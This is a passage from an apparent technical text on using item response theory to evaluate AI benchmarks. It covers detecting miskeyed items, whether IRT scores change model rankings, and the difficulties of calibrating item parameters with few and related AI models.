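In the 2PL, a miskeyed item, like the harmless requests in the refuse-or-answer example, usually gets a negative discrimination, or one near zero if only positive values are allowed. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items were mislabelled.

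A negative discrimination does not prove a fault, though. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) fitted an unrestricted 2PL to 112 language models on 3,000 questions from ten benchmarks, and many discriminations were near or below zero. They conclude that no single ability can rank the models. But their fit was poor. For 42.5% of the questions, it predicted that nearly all models would pass or nearly all would fail, while the models were unanimous on only 2.7%.

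Yao and colleagues also point out that stronger models often fail questions that weaker ones pass. This is compatible with monotonicity. If a strong model has a 70% chance of passing each question and a weak one has a 50% chance, the strong model will still fail 30% of the questions that the weak one passes.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for falling curves more directly. They collected the answers of 114 AI models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, some factual and some asking which of several responses is best. Their response model adds a ceiling, d, to the 3PL:

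P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

They estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the rest of their subset, then fitted each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 0, the curve falls from c towards zero. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted better, and ranked the flagged items by how much better it fitted.

This flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had the wrong answer key. Across all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

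GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments for both answers, so the 95% partly measures agreement among strong AI models, which may share mistakes. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had experts review the questions that their statistical method flagged on nine benchmarks. The experts found that up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

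Much of the benefit is available without fitting curves. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, 91.5% of the top 200 were wrong. Both methods need enough AI models. With only seven, the curve-fitting method's precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

Some flagged items are sound, including six from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had checked. On these six, weak models seem to guess, while strong models tend to choose the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong answer key can produce the same pattern of responses, so someone has to read the question to tell whether the item is sound.

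The flagged items can also reveal AI models that have learned a benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores responses for use in training, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged items in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with leaked data or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

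### Comparing an item with the rest of the test

An evaluator can check monotonicity without assuming any formula for the curves. For each item, the evaluator counts each AI model's passes on the other items, groups the models by this score, and compares the groups' pass rates on that item. The table shows invented results for 200 AI models in four groups of 50.

| Item | Lowest scores on the rest | Second group | Third group | Highest scores on the rest |
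|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 40% | 68% | 90% |
| Wrong key | 26% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| Best level in the middle | 24% | 66% | 70% | 28% |

If the ordering theorem's assumptions hold, groups of models with higher scores on the other items have higher traits, so their true pass rate on the item cannot be lower. The score must exclude the item itself, because otherwise passing it would help put a model in a higher group. Small dips in the observed pass rate can be due to chance. With 50 models per group and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 10 percentage points.

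The item whose best level is in the middle has a correlation of only about 0.04 with the group number, so judging it by that correlation alone would make it look like noise.

Mokken scale analysis includes this kind of check. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) describes it as a method that sorts items into scales and can test the assumptions of response models that specify no formula for the curve. The sorting relies on a coefficient called H. For two items, H compares the number of AI models that pass the harder item but fail the easier one with the number expected by chance. If 80 of 100 models pass the easy item and 40 pass the hard one, chance would produce 8 such cases. If there are only 2, H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Analysts usually want each item to have an H of at least 0.3 with the rest of its scale. A miskeyed item tends to have a negative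 H.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* compares several checks for faulty items, using benchmarks where the faulty items are known. One check fits the best curve that never falls between an item and the total score, and another fits such a curve between pairs of items. The figures below are the chance that a check ranks a faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one.

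| Benchmark | Curve against the total score | Curves between pairs of items | Correlation with the remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MMLU (five subjects) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

No check is best on all three, so an evaluator might as well start with the simplest.

All these checks assume that most of the other items are sound and have rising curves. The ten caution criteria would easily pass the checks. Reckless and timid agents would both score low on nine of the criteria and mostly fail the tenth, while balanced agents would pass it, so the pass rate on the tenth would rise from the low-scoring group to the high-scoring one. An evaluator could discover that the low-scoring group contains two opposite kinds of agent only by looking at how those agents failed.

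## Do rankings change when item response theory replaces the pass rate?

If every AI model answers every item and the analyst fits the Rasch model, the ranking can't change, because the Rasch estimate depends only on the number of passes. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about local cultures, found a rank correlation of 0.9999 between θ, the item response theory estimate, and accuracy on the same questions. It describes θ as a monotonic re-expression of accuracy, but this is exactly true only of the Rasch model.

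Rankings can change under the 2PL and the 3PL. Several studies report that they do, and that the new rankings sometimes agree better with an outside standard. However, most of these studies also changed something other than the scoring formula.

### Four changes under one name

| Change | How it can move an AI model | Can an evaluator make it and still report pass rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting items by discrimination | Passes on steep items count for more | No |
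| Choosing fewer or different items | The model may be unusually good or bad at the chosen items | Yes |
| Correcting for missing answers | A model that skipped the hard items loses its advantage | Only by using the items that all models answered |
| Dropping faulty items | A model that agreed with a wrong answer key loses those passes | Yes |

Only the weighting of items is specific to IRT. If a study selects better items and scores them with θ, any improvement in its ranking may be due entirely to the better items.

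Correcting for missing answers has no effect when the data are complete, although it made a large difference in Kang's simulations. *The Masked Advantage* uses θ partly to make this correction when comparing results on question sets that differ in difficulty.

Dropping faulty items usually has a small effect. Land and Bikel flagged about 4% of their items. On the flagged preference items, the Skywork model agreed with the key about 40 percentage points more often than similar models did. If 4% of a benchmark's items were like this, they would raise Skywork's score relative to those models by 0.04 × 40, or 1.6 percentage points. That could move it several places on a leaderboard where scores are close, but few models have such an advantage.

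### Weighting alone, on complete data

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences in item discrimination within each of their eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. But those tests don't show how much the ranking would change.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with b = 0, divided equally between discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, and two AI models both have θ = 0. If one model's pass rate is 1 percentage point higher by chance, the weighted total reverses their order about 20% of the time. It reverses a 2-point lead about 5% of the time and a 3-point lead less than 1% of the time. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is 2.2 points, so the weights mostly reorder models that the pass rate could not reliably separate. Reversals of larger leads suggest that the weights reflect something else,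 such as a second trait.

Cong and colleagues report both θ and accuracy for language models that grade students' answers. They use the Rasch model with extra terms for groups of answers, so big changes in ranking would be surprising. Nine of the graders rank in the same order by either score on each of two datasets, apart from one tie in accuracy. The ranking changes much more between datasets. OpenChat 3.5 is eighth of the nine on one dataset and first on the other, whichever score is used.

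Li and colleagues made the largest comparison, using the 3PL and the whole item bank of each benchmark. They had already removed items that nearly every model passed or that barely correlated with the total score. The correlation between θ and accuracy was 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. These correlations are a poor measure of ranking changes, because a curved relationship can lower an ordinary correlation without changing the models' order. In the rankings themselves, 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved by more than ten places.

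How much that matters depends on the number of models. Li and colleagues give these shares for more than 3,000 models, but the shares fit better with the roughly 400 models held out for testing. Ten places in a table of 4,000 models is only a quarter of one percent, and it would be remarkable if most models moved less than that. If the shares do describe thousands of models, the changes are even smaller relative to the size of the table.

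A new set of questions would also change the ranking, even if the scoring stayed the same. Li and colleagues split each benchmark at random into two halves and ranked the models by pass rate on each half. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.985 on GSM8K and 0.994 on HellaSwag. A rank correlation of ρ among n models corresponds to a typical shift of about n√((1 − ρ)/6) places. After adjusting for the greater length of the whole benchmark, a new set of questions of the same size would typically move a model by about 15 places out of 420 on GSM8K and 9 out of 386 on HellaSwag. Roughly half the models on GSM8K and a quarter on HellaSwag would move by more than ten places. Replacing the pass rate with θ therefore seems to change the ranking about as much as replacing the questions would, or less.

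### The Brazilian exam

Taschetto and Fileto found larger changes on Brazil's university entrance exam, the ENEM. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, they scored ten language models with the official 3PL parameters, which the exam authority estimates from human candidates' answers. The ranking changed only in the middle of the table.

| AI model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | θ | Rank by θ |
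|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 4 | 1.74 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 5 | 1.27 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 6 | 1.73 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 7 | 1.70 | 6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 63.1% | 8 | 1.20 | 8 |

DeepSeek R1 passed 135 of 179 questions and GPT-4o passed 134, but their θ values differ by 0.46. In the table, o4-mini and GPT-4o also come close to reversing order, because their θ values are almost the same even though their pass rates are nearly 10 percentage points apart.

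The reason is probably that the exam measures several abilities, since it covers mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages. DeepSeek R1 passed 68% of the mathematics questions and GPT-4o passed 30%, but GPT-4o did better in the other three areas. Mathematics was the hardest area for both people and AI models, and passes on hard questions count for less under the 3PL because they may be guesses. This could explain why R1's strength in mathematics raised its θ so little.

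The exam authority gives candidates a separate score in each of the four areas, and Taschetto and Fileto report these scores for the AI models. Averaged across the four areas, the scores are 1.44 for DeepSeek R1, 1.28 for GPT-4o and 1.18 for DeepSeek V3, the same order as their pass rates. R1's fall to seventh place therefore depends on combining the four areas into a single θ, and isn't good evidence that its pass rate overstated its ability.

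Models with equal pass rates in one area can also have different values of θ. In Taschetto and Fileto's four-trait model, o1 and o3-mini each passed 44 of the 45 human-science questions, but o1 scored 2.06 and o3-mini 2.56, mainly because they failed different questions. Llama 4 Scout passed 12 of 44 mathematics questions and Llama 4 Maverick passed 14, yet their separately estimated mathematics scores were 0.92 and −0.52. Guessing among five options per question would produce about nine passes, not far below either model's total, so both estimates must be very uncertain. Taschetto and Fileto give no error margins for them.

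An advantage of the human calibration is that its item parameters should be precise, because so many people take the exam. But the parameters are based on people's answers, and a question that separates strong students from weak ones may not do the same for AI models.

On complete data, θ and the pass rate usually produce similar rankings, and most of the changes are among models with similar pass rates. Bigger changes can occur when a test mixes several abilities, but then both the single θ and the pass rate are questionable.

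### Fluid Benchmarking: scoring and selection separated

Hofmann and colleagues made it possible to separate the effects of scoring and item selection. They calibrated the items on 102 language models, then tested their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, on six others at many points during training. This gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

To judge validity, they compared each checkpoint's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another meant to test the same capability. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. The table shows the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

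| Items per benchmark | Random items, pass rate | Random items, θ | Adaptive items, θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With ten items, the full method nearly halves the rank distance, from 20.0 to 10.1. Scoring accounts for 5.9 places of the reduction and adaptive selection for the other 4.0. With 500 items, scoring reduces the distance by only 0.7 places and selection by 0.1. The pass rate on the entire benchmark has a rank distance of 9.1.

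The 0.7 difference may not be reliable. The pass rate's rank distance rose from 15.2 with 50 random items to 16.9 with 100, presumably by chance, since more items should lower it. The comparison also uses only six training runs.

Using θ instead of the pass rate helped some models much more than others. With 100 items, it reduced the rank distance from 23.1 to 8.3 for Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model, but left it almost unchanged for K2-65B, the largest (5.1 by pass rate and 5.2 by θ). This may be because small models pass many multiple-choice questions by luck, and the 2PL gives little weight to questions that weak and strong models pass about equally often.

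Even the middle column may combine the effect of discrimination weights with a correction for item difficulty. If an evaluator compares a checkpoint's results on ten random items with other models' results on the whole benchmark, θ corrects for how hard those ten items happened to be. A Rasch score would make the same correction without discrimination weights, so including one would have shown how much the weights contributed.

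Adaptive selection also avoids mislabelled items. On MMLU, a random set of 100 items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. This helps, but replacing less than one item in 100 can't account for much of the difference in rank distance.

Results for safety benchmarks follow a similar pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used short tests to predict scores on eight full benchmarks. With about ten items, adaptive selection had 18–34% less error than random selection on three of the benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful when an evaluator can run only a few items.

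### *Lost in Benchmarks?*: seven models and 21 pairs

The largest improvement in a ranking came from changing which items were used. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They used a neural network to estimate four parameters for each item, including a ceiling on the chance of passing, and then selected the items with the most Fisher information, which measures how much an item adds to the precision of the θ estimate.

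The reference ranking combined two public leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two responses. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. For the stronger models, τ with this reference was 0.24 using all the items and 0.90 using the 1,000 most informative ones.

These figures come from very few models. A τ of 0.9048 equals 19/21, which implies seven models (21 pairs) with one pair out of order. The results that include weaker models imply ten models (45 pairs). The table converts τ into the number of pairs whose order differs from the human ranking.

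| Items used | Seven stronger models, out of 21 pairs | Ten models, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 at random | 8 | 8 |
| 400 most informative | 3 | 7 |
| 1,000 most informative | 1 | 7 |

With all the items, every disagreement is between two of the stronger models. With the 1,000 most informative items, there are still seven disagreements, but only one is between two of the stronger models. If both columns use the same 1,000 items, the other six must involve a weaker model. The variance of the scores is consistent with this. When the weaker models are included, it falls from 0.043 with all the items to 0.004 with the selected ones. The selected items seem to have improved the order of the stronger models while making it harder to tell strong models from weak ones.

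A random order of seven models would have eight or fewer disagreements with the human ranking 28% of the time, so the result for all the items could be due to chance. It would have one or none only 0.14% of the time, so the selected items' agreement with the human ranking is unlikely to be luck, even though Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of selecting them.

It is much less clear that the same items would work for other models. The 21 pairs are not independent, since moving one model from last place to first changes the order of six pairs. Zhou and colleagues also estimated the item parameters from the same models' answers, and calibration with so few models is unreliable. A fairer test would use the selected items to rank models whose answers were not used to choose them.

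The experiment also provides little evidence about θ as a score, because it varied which items were counted, not how they were weighted. An evaluator who trusted the result could report the pass rate on the 1,000 items instead of θ.

### BenchMIRT: better predictions, slightly worse rankings

In Ai2's tests, its multidimensional method, BenchMIRT, correctly predicted 79% of individual answers it had not seen. A simpler method, which assumed that each model would do as well on every question as it did on the benchmark overall, correctly predicted 70%. But the benchmark's plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on randomly chosen held-out questions.

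An example with two invented models shows how both results can be true. Half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard.

| AI model | Passes easy questions | Passes hard questions | Overall pass rate | Correct predictions from the overall pass rate | Correct predictions from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Q | 80% | 24% | 52% | 52% | 78% |

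A forecaster who knows only the overall pass rates predicts that each model will pass every question, because both rates are above 50%. This is correct 60% of the time for P and 52% of the time for Q. A second forecaster, who knows only which questions are hard, predicts passes on the easy ones and failures on the hard ones, and is right much more often for both models. But the second forecaster makes the same predictions for P and Q and so can't tell which model is stronger, while the first can tell from the pass rates.

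Predicting single answers therefore depends mainly on information about the items, whereas ranking requires information about the models. The pass rate has another advantage in Ai2's ranking test, because the target was performance on random items from the same benchmark, and the pass rate on other random items estimates this directly. It includes every ability that the benchmark tests, in the right proportions. BenchMIRT summarizes each model with a few numbers, so it may miss an ability that matters for only a small share of the items.

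If BenchMIRT's response model were exactly right and its parameters were known, its estimates should rank the AI models at least as well as the average does. Their small disadvantage suggests some misfit or estimation error. This test gives an evaluator making the pool claim a good reason to prefer the average. It is less relevant to the trait claim, because performance on more items from the same benchmark may depend on the same unwanted influences.

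### What could show that a changed ranking is better?

Many studies treat the full benchmark score as the truth. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) did so for tasks such as summarization and translation, where answers receive continuous scores. Its adaptive method reached a τ of 0.75 with the full ranking while using 2% of the items, compared with about 0.62 for random items. This is useful evidence that a short test can replace a long one. It can't show that θ ranks models better than the full average, because the comparison assumes the full average is correct.

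Stability is another common criterion. When Li and colleagues compared random halves, θ gave more consistent rankings than the pass rate on all five benchmarks. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation was 0.943 with the pass rate and 0.981 with θ. The difference was smaller on HellaSwag, at 0.994 and 0.996. A more stable ranking contains less noise, but it may still measure the wrong trait. In the refuse-or-answer example, a score for strictness could be very stable and still be a poor measure of caution.

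A second benchmark is a better test, as long as it measures the same trait. Hofmann and colleagues ranked models on the second benchmark by accuracy, which is itself a pass rate. This should, if anything, favour the pass rate over θ, so the advantage of θ on short tests is more convincing. But it also means that their criterion has whatever faults pass rates have.

Li and colleagues instead scored both benchmarks the same way, first by pass rate and then by θ. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.504 for pass rates and 0.738 for θ. The correlation between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions was 0.439 for pass rates and 0.904 for θ. These are the largest gains for θ in any comparison with an outside test, and noise in short tests probably accounts for part of them. θ may also give more weight to something the two tests share besides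 the subject, such as the multiple-choice format. Comparing θ on one test with the pass rate on the other would help distinguish these explanations.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* points out that safety benchmarks target different harms. Safety evaluators may therefore not have a suitable second benchmark for checking a new ranking. If a new ranking on refusing harmful requests disagrees with a ranking on truthfulness, both could be right.

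Scores can also be judged by whether they rise during training, since later checkpoints of a model should usually be better than earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. With 500 random items, the correlation was 0.79 for the pass rate and 0.85 for θ. Fluid Benchmarking reached 0.88. The pass rate on the full benchmarks also reached 0.85.

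Judging a measure by whether scores improve steadily during training can also favour the wrong result. The language model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its performance on TruthfulQA fell. But when Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single θ across all six benchmarks, its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the response model emphasized the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They therefore fitted each benchmark separately.

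The broadest comparison with outside rankings is in medicine. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 71 language models on the same 1,100 multiple-choice questions by pass rate and by θ from the 2PL, then compared both rankings with independent evaluations of some of the models. The last column below converts the differences in τ into approximate numbers of pairs.

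| Outside ranking | AI models | Pairs | Extra pairs in the right order with θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on medical conversations | 36 | 630 | 7 |
| The same, expert prompts or voters | 21 | 210 | 4 |
| Medical safety | 14 | 91 | 2 |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 66 | 1 |
| Health conversations | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| Suite of clinical tasks | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Clinical note generation | 14 | 91 | −1 |

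Luo and colleagues summarize the first six rows as four wins for θ, two ties and no losses. They treat the last row separately because neither ranking correlated clearly with its results. The gains are fairly consistent but tiny. The four wins add up to 14 pairs out of 997, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On the medical votes, the average distance from the outside ranking fell from 5.8 places to 5.4.

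They also recalculated θ after removing 455 questions that did not fit the main factor of their topic. This put about one more pair in the right order on the medical votes and made no difference in the other six rows.

Even these small gains may not be due to the discrimination weights. Luo and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each of 11 topics, then averaged the standardized values. Averaging θ across topics can change a ranking even under the Rasch model, which weights all items equally. If every item in two topics has a difficulty of zero, a model that passes 95% of one topic and 55% of the other has an average θ of 1.57 and an average pass rate of 75%. A model that passes 76% of each has a lower average θ, 1.15, but a higher average pass rate, 76%.

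In a stronger test, the evaluator would fix the item parameters using older AI models, then give the complete benchmark to many new ones. The evaluator would then compare the pass-rate and item response theory rankings with an outcome that neither score helped define, such as success on professional tasks for a capability benchmark, or the rate of harmful responses in real use for a safety benchmark.

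Only pairs of models that the two scores rank differently can show which score is better. If θ ordered 60% of those pairs correctly, an evaluator would need about 200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting its advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so in practice the evaluator would need more. None of the comparisons with outside rankings comes close to that number.

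## Can item response models be fitted to so few AI models?

A pass rate requires only one AI model's answers, but an IRT score also requires item parameters estimated from the answers of many models. Tests for people often have thousands of test takers and perhaps a hundred items, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have more items than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and 5,067 items, so the 2PL needed 10,134 item parameters, two for each item.

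### One column of answers per item

Adding items to a benchmark makes the estimate of each AI model's θ more precise, but it does little to improve the discrimination estimates for existing items. An item's discrimination estimate depends on one column of the response table, which contains a single pass or fail per model.

The table below shows how precise that estimate can be in good conditions, when the models are independent and their trait levels are known and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The middle columns are for an item with a = 1 and b = 0. The last column is for the earlier five-item example, where the 2PL ranked D above B because of item 4's high discrimination.

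| AI models used for calibration | Standard error of a | Range of 95% of estimates | Chance that calibration errors put B above D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 1.73 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.48 to 1.52 | 19% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 4% |
| 1,600 | 0.07 | 0.87 to 1.13 | less than 0.1% |

With 100 AI models, two items that discriminate equally well could easily get discrimination estimates of 0.5 and 1.5, and the 2PL would then give the second item three times the weight of the first. The Rasch model doesn't estimate item discriminations, and errors in its difficulty estimates can't change the ranking of AI models that answered the same items. In *Small N Justifies Rasch Model*, Lord (1983) gave the classic advice to use the Rasch model when samples are small.

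In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the errors in the item parameters also shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test takers, once N reached 100. Halving the errors therefore takes four times as many models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test taker.

The paper's remedy is to record the probability each model gives to the correct option, which provides more information than a pass or a fail. In the simulations, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 pass/fail models reduced the item errors slightly more than adding another 100 pass/fail models did. The size of this gain depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and the researchers chose that noise level themselves. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and a model that reasons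 before answering has no simple probability to record.

### Items that split the sample perfectly

Some discriminations have no finite estimate. Suppose six AI models have trait levels of −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the three weakest fail an item while the three strongest pass it. With b = 0, the likelihood of these results keeps rising with the discrimination:

| Discrimination a | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
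|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the six results | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The likelihood approaches 1 as the curve turns into a vertical step, so the fitting program pushes a towards infinity. But the item may be ordinary, since an item with a = 1 would produce this perfect split 16% of the time (first entry in the table).

Adding models makes perfect splits less common among items of medium difficulty, but they remain common among very hard and very easy items. For example, an item that only the top-ranked model passes splits the sample perfectly.

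Perfect splits are also more common when models fall into clusters, such as older and newer systems. Suppose 50 models are at θ = −2 and 50 are at θ = 2. An item with a = 3 and b = 0 would split them perfectly 78% of the time. If the same 100 models were evenly spaced from −2 to 2, this would happen in fewer than one sample in 10,000, because the models close to the item's difficulty would each have about an even chance of passing.

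The usual solution is a prior that makes extreme discriminations implausible. In the six-model example, if ln a has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its most plausible value corresponds to a = 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1, it corresponds to a = 2.6. Both estimates are usable, but the difference between them comes entirely from the analyst's choice of prior.

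### How well discriminations held up on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how stable their item discriminations were by randomly splitting the AI models into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. They averaged the results over ten splits.

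| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some loss is unavoidable, because the highest estimates are high partly by chance. If all 520 AdvBench items had a true discrimination of 1 and each half had 96 models, the top 25 would average about 1.56 in the first half and 1 in the second, keeping 64%. The real estimates kept only 28%, which suggests that many of the top ones were diverging to infinity.

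The improvement with priors is real but harder to interpret, because a prior strong enough to force every discrimination to equal 1 would keep 100%, yet the estimates would then contain no information about which items are better. Correlating the two halves' estimates would test more directly whether the same items stand out.

These results are compatible with the statistical tests that rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, because a test can show that discriminations differ without showing which items have the high ones. On HarmBench, giving each of the 296 items its own discrimination raised twice the log-likelihood by about 1,200, or roughly 4 per item. If all the discriminations were equal, the expected gain in a large sample would be about 1 per item.

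Whether a gain of 4 justifies an extra parameter depends on the criterion. AIC, which is designed for good prediction, has a penalty of 2 per parameter, and the 2PL has the better AIC on all eight benchmarks. With 170 models, BIC's penalty is about 5.1 per parameter, and equal discriminations give the better BIC on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty and use the 2PL with priors. Their choice seems reasonable for selecting items, but it is less well supported for ranking two models by small differences in their weighted totals.

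More complex response models did worse. The 4PL, which adds a ceiling to the 3PL, sometimes had a lower likelihood than the 3PL. The 4PL includes the 3PL as a special case, so its maximum likelihood can't be lower, and the fitting program must have failed to find the 4PL's maximum.

### 192 models, but how many test takers?

The standard errors above assume that the AI models are independent. Four developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google) made 88 of the 192 models in the safety study. Models from different developers can also be related. The list includes versions of Meta's Llama that NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Nous Research modified, as well as two entries that appear to be the same model under different names.

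The formula for groups of related criteria gives an idea of how much information is lost when models are related. Suppose 192 models form 16 families of 12, and within each family the results on an item correlate at 0.2 after allowing for θ. The 192 models then provide only as much information about the item's difficulty as 192 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 60 independent models would.

The problem also arises with agents, which combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has results for 134 such combinations on 500 items. Combinations that share a language model or a scaffold are not fully separate test takers, and their θ partly measures the scaffold.

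Families can affect the scores as well as the error margins. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* compared θ with the average probability of a correct answer on questions about government and politics, using thousands of leaderboard entries. Models with similar averages fell into separate bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Weighting the questions by discrimination nearly merged the bands. This was expected because the 2PL estimates θ from the weighted total, so the merging is not evidence that the families are alike. It does mean that how whole families rank against each other depends on the discriminations, which depend partly on how many models from each family were in the calibration.

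A model's score can therefore change when the calibrating set changes, even if its answers stay the same. In the five-item example, D has a θ of 0.78. If recalibrating on a new set of models lowered item 4's discrimination from 2 to 1, D's θ would fall to −0.11, while its pass rate would still be 40%. An evaluator can prevent such changes by fixing the item parameters, but the scores would then keep any errors from the original calibration.

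### When the software fails

The standard calibration method, marginal maximum likelihood, also averages over an assumed distribution of ability, θ, which is usually normal. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) points out that this choice can affect the item parameters and the scores, and that theories of a trait seldom imply a normal distribution. There is even less reason to expect one for AI models, because the sample consists of whichever models developers released and someone tested.

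Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers from three common IRT models, and compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameters), variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network.

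The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled better could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. An evaluator with a large benchmark and a small, clustered set of models may therefore find that none of the four tools works well. The answers were simulated from IRT models, so the failures can't be explained by real AI models being unsuited to IRT.

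The *Conclusion* to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement is more optimistic, saying that Rasch and 2PL models fit AI benchmark data well. Even if they do, a model can fit the answers well overall while many of its estimates of item discrimination are far from the true values. Li and colleagues also say that two earlier IRT studies of language model benchmarks reported no fit diagnostics.

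Fitting can fail numerically even when there are many models. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tried to fit the 2PL to the results of 2,211 models on six benchmarks. The widely used program mirt converged on the two smallest benchmarks (541 and 756 items) but not on the other four (1,192 to 12,032 items). Qu and colleagues attribute this to awkward patterns in the data, such as items that nearly every model passes or fails.

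Their own algorithm worked on all six benchmarks and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. It solves a computing problem but can't add information that the answers lack. The proof that it converges assumes the estimates stay within bounds, so an item with a perfect split would still need a limit or a prior.

A program can also finish normally but return poor estimates. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, py-irt, a popular program that uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared variational inference with a method that finds the most plausible parameters under a prior. It used 53 sets of real results and calculated the average rank correlation between the two methods' estimates.

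| Response model | Correlation for difficulty | Correlation for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.93 | none estimated |
| 3PL | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Under the 2PL, the discriminations from the two methods correlated at only 0.13. Variational inference had pushed the discriminations towards zero, so Dhar and colleagues used the other method for their main 2PL and 3PL results. An analyst who had used only variational inference might not have noticed the problem. Fitting the items a second time with different software is an easy way to check for it.

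### The same questions in eleven languages

Dhar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether item parameters stay similar when the items are translated. They gave 102 language models the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and fitted response models separately for each language. If an item's discrimination were a lasting property of the problem, it should be similar in, say, German and Thai.

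Under the 2PL, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Noise is probably not the main reason the correlation for discrimination was so low. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves of 51 within one language, the discriminations from the two halves correlated at 0.61 on average. Random halves can contain models from the same families, so this figure may overstate how well discriminations would agree between sets of unrelated models, but it is much higher than 0.10.

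This gives some support to the Rasch position in *3PL IRT or Rasch?* that differences in slope are specific to how one sample responded to the items. But translation can change what an item tests. A problem might separate strong models from weak ones in English, while in Swahili it mainly separates models that know Swahili from those that don't. The discrimination estimates could then differ between the two languages even if both were accurate.

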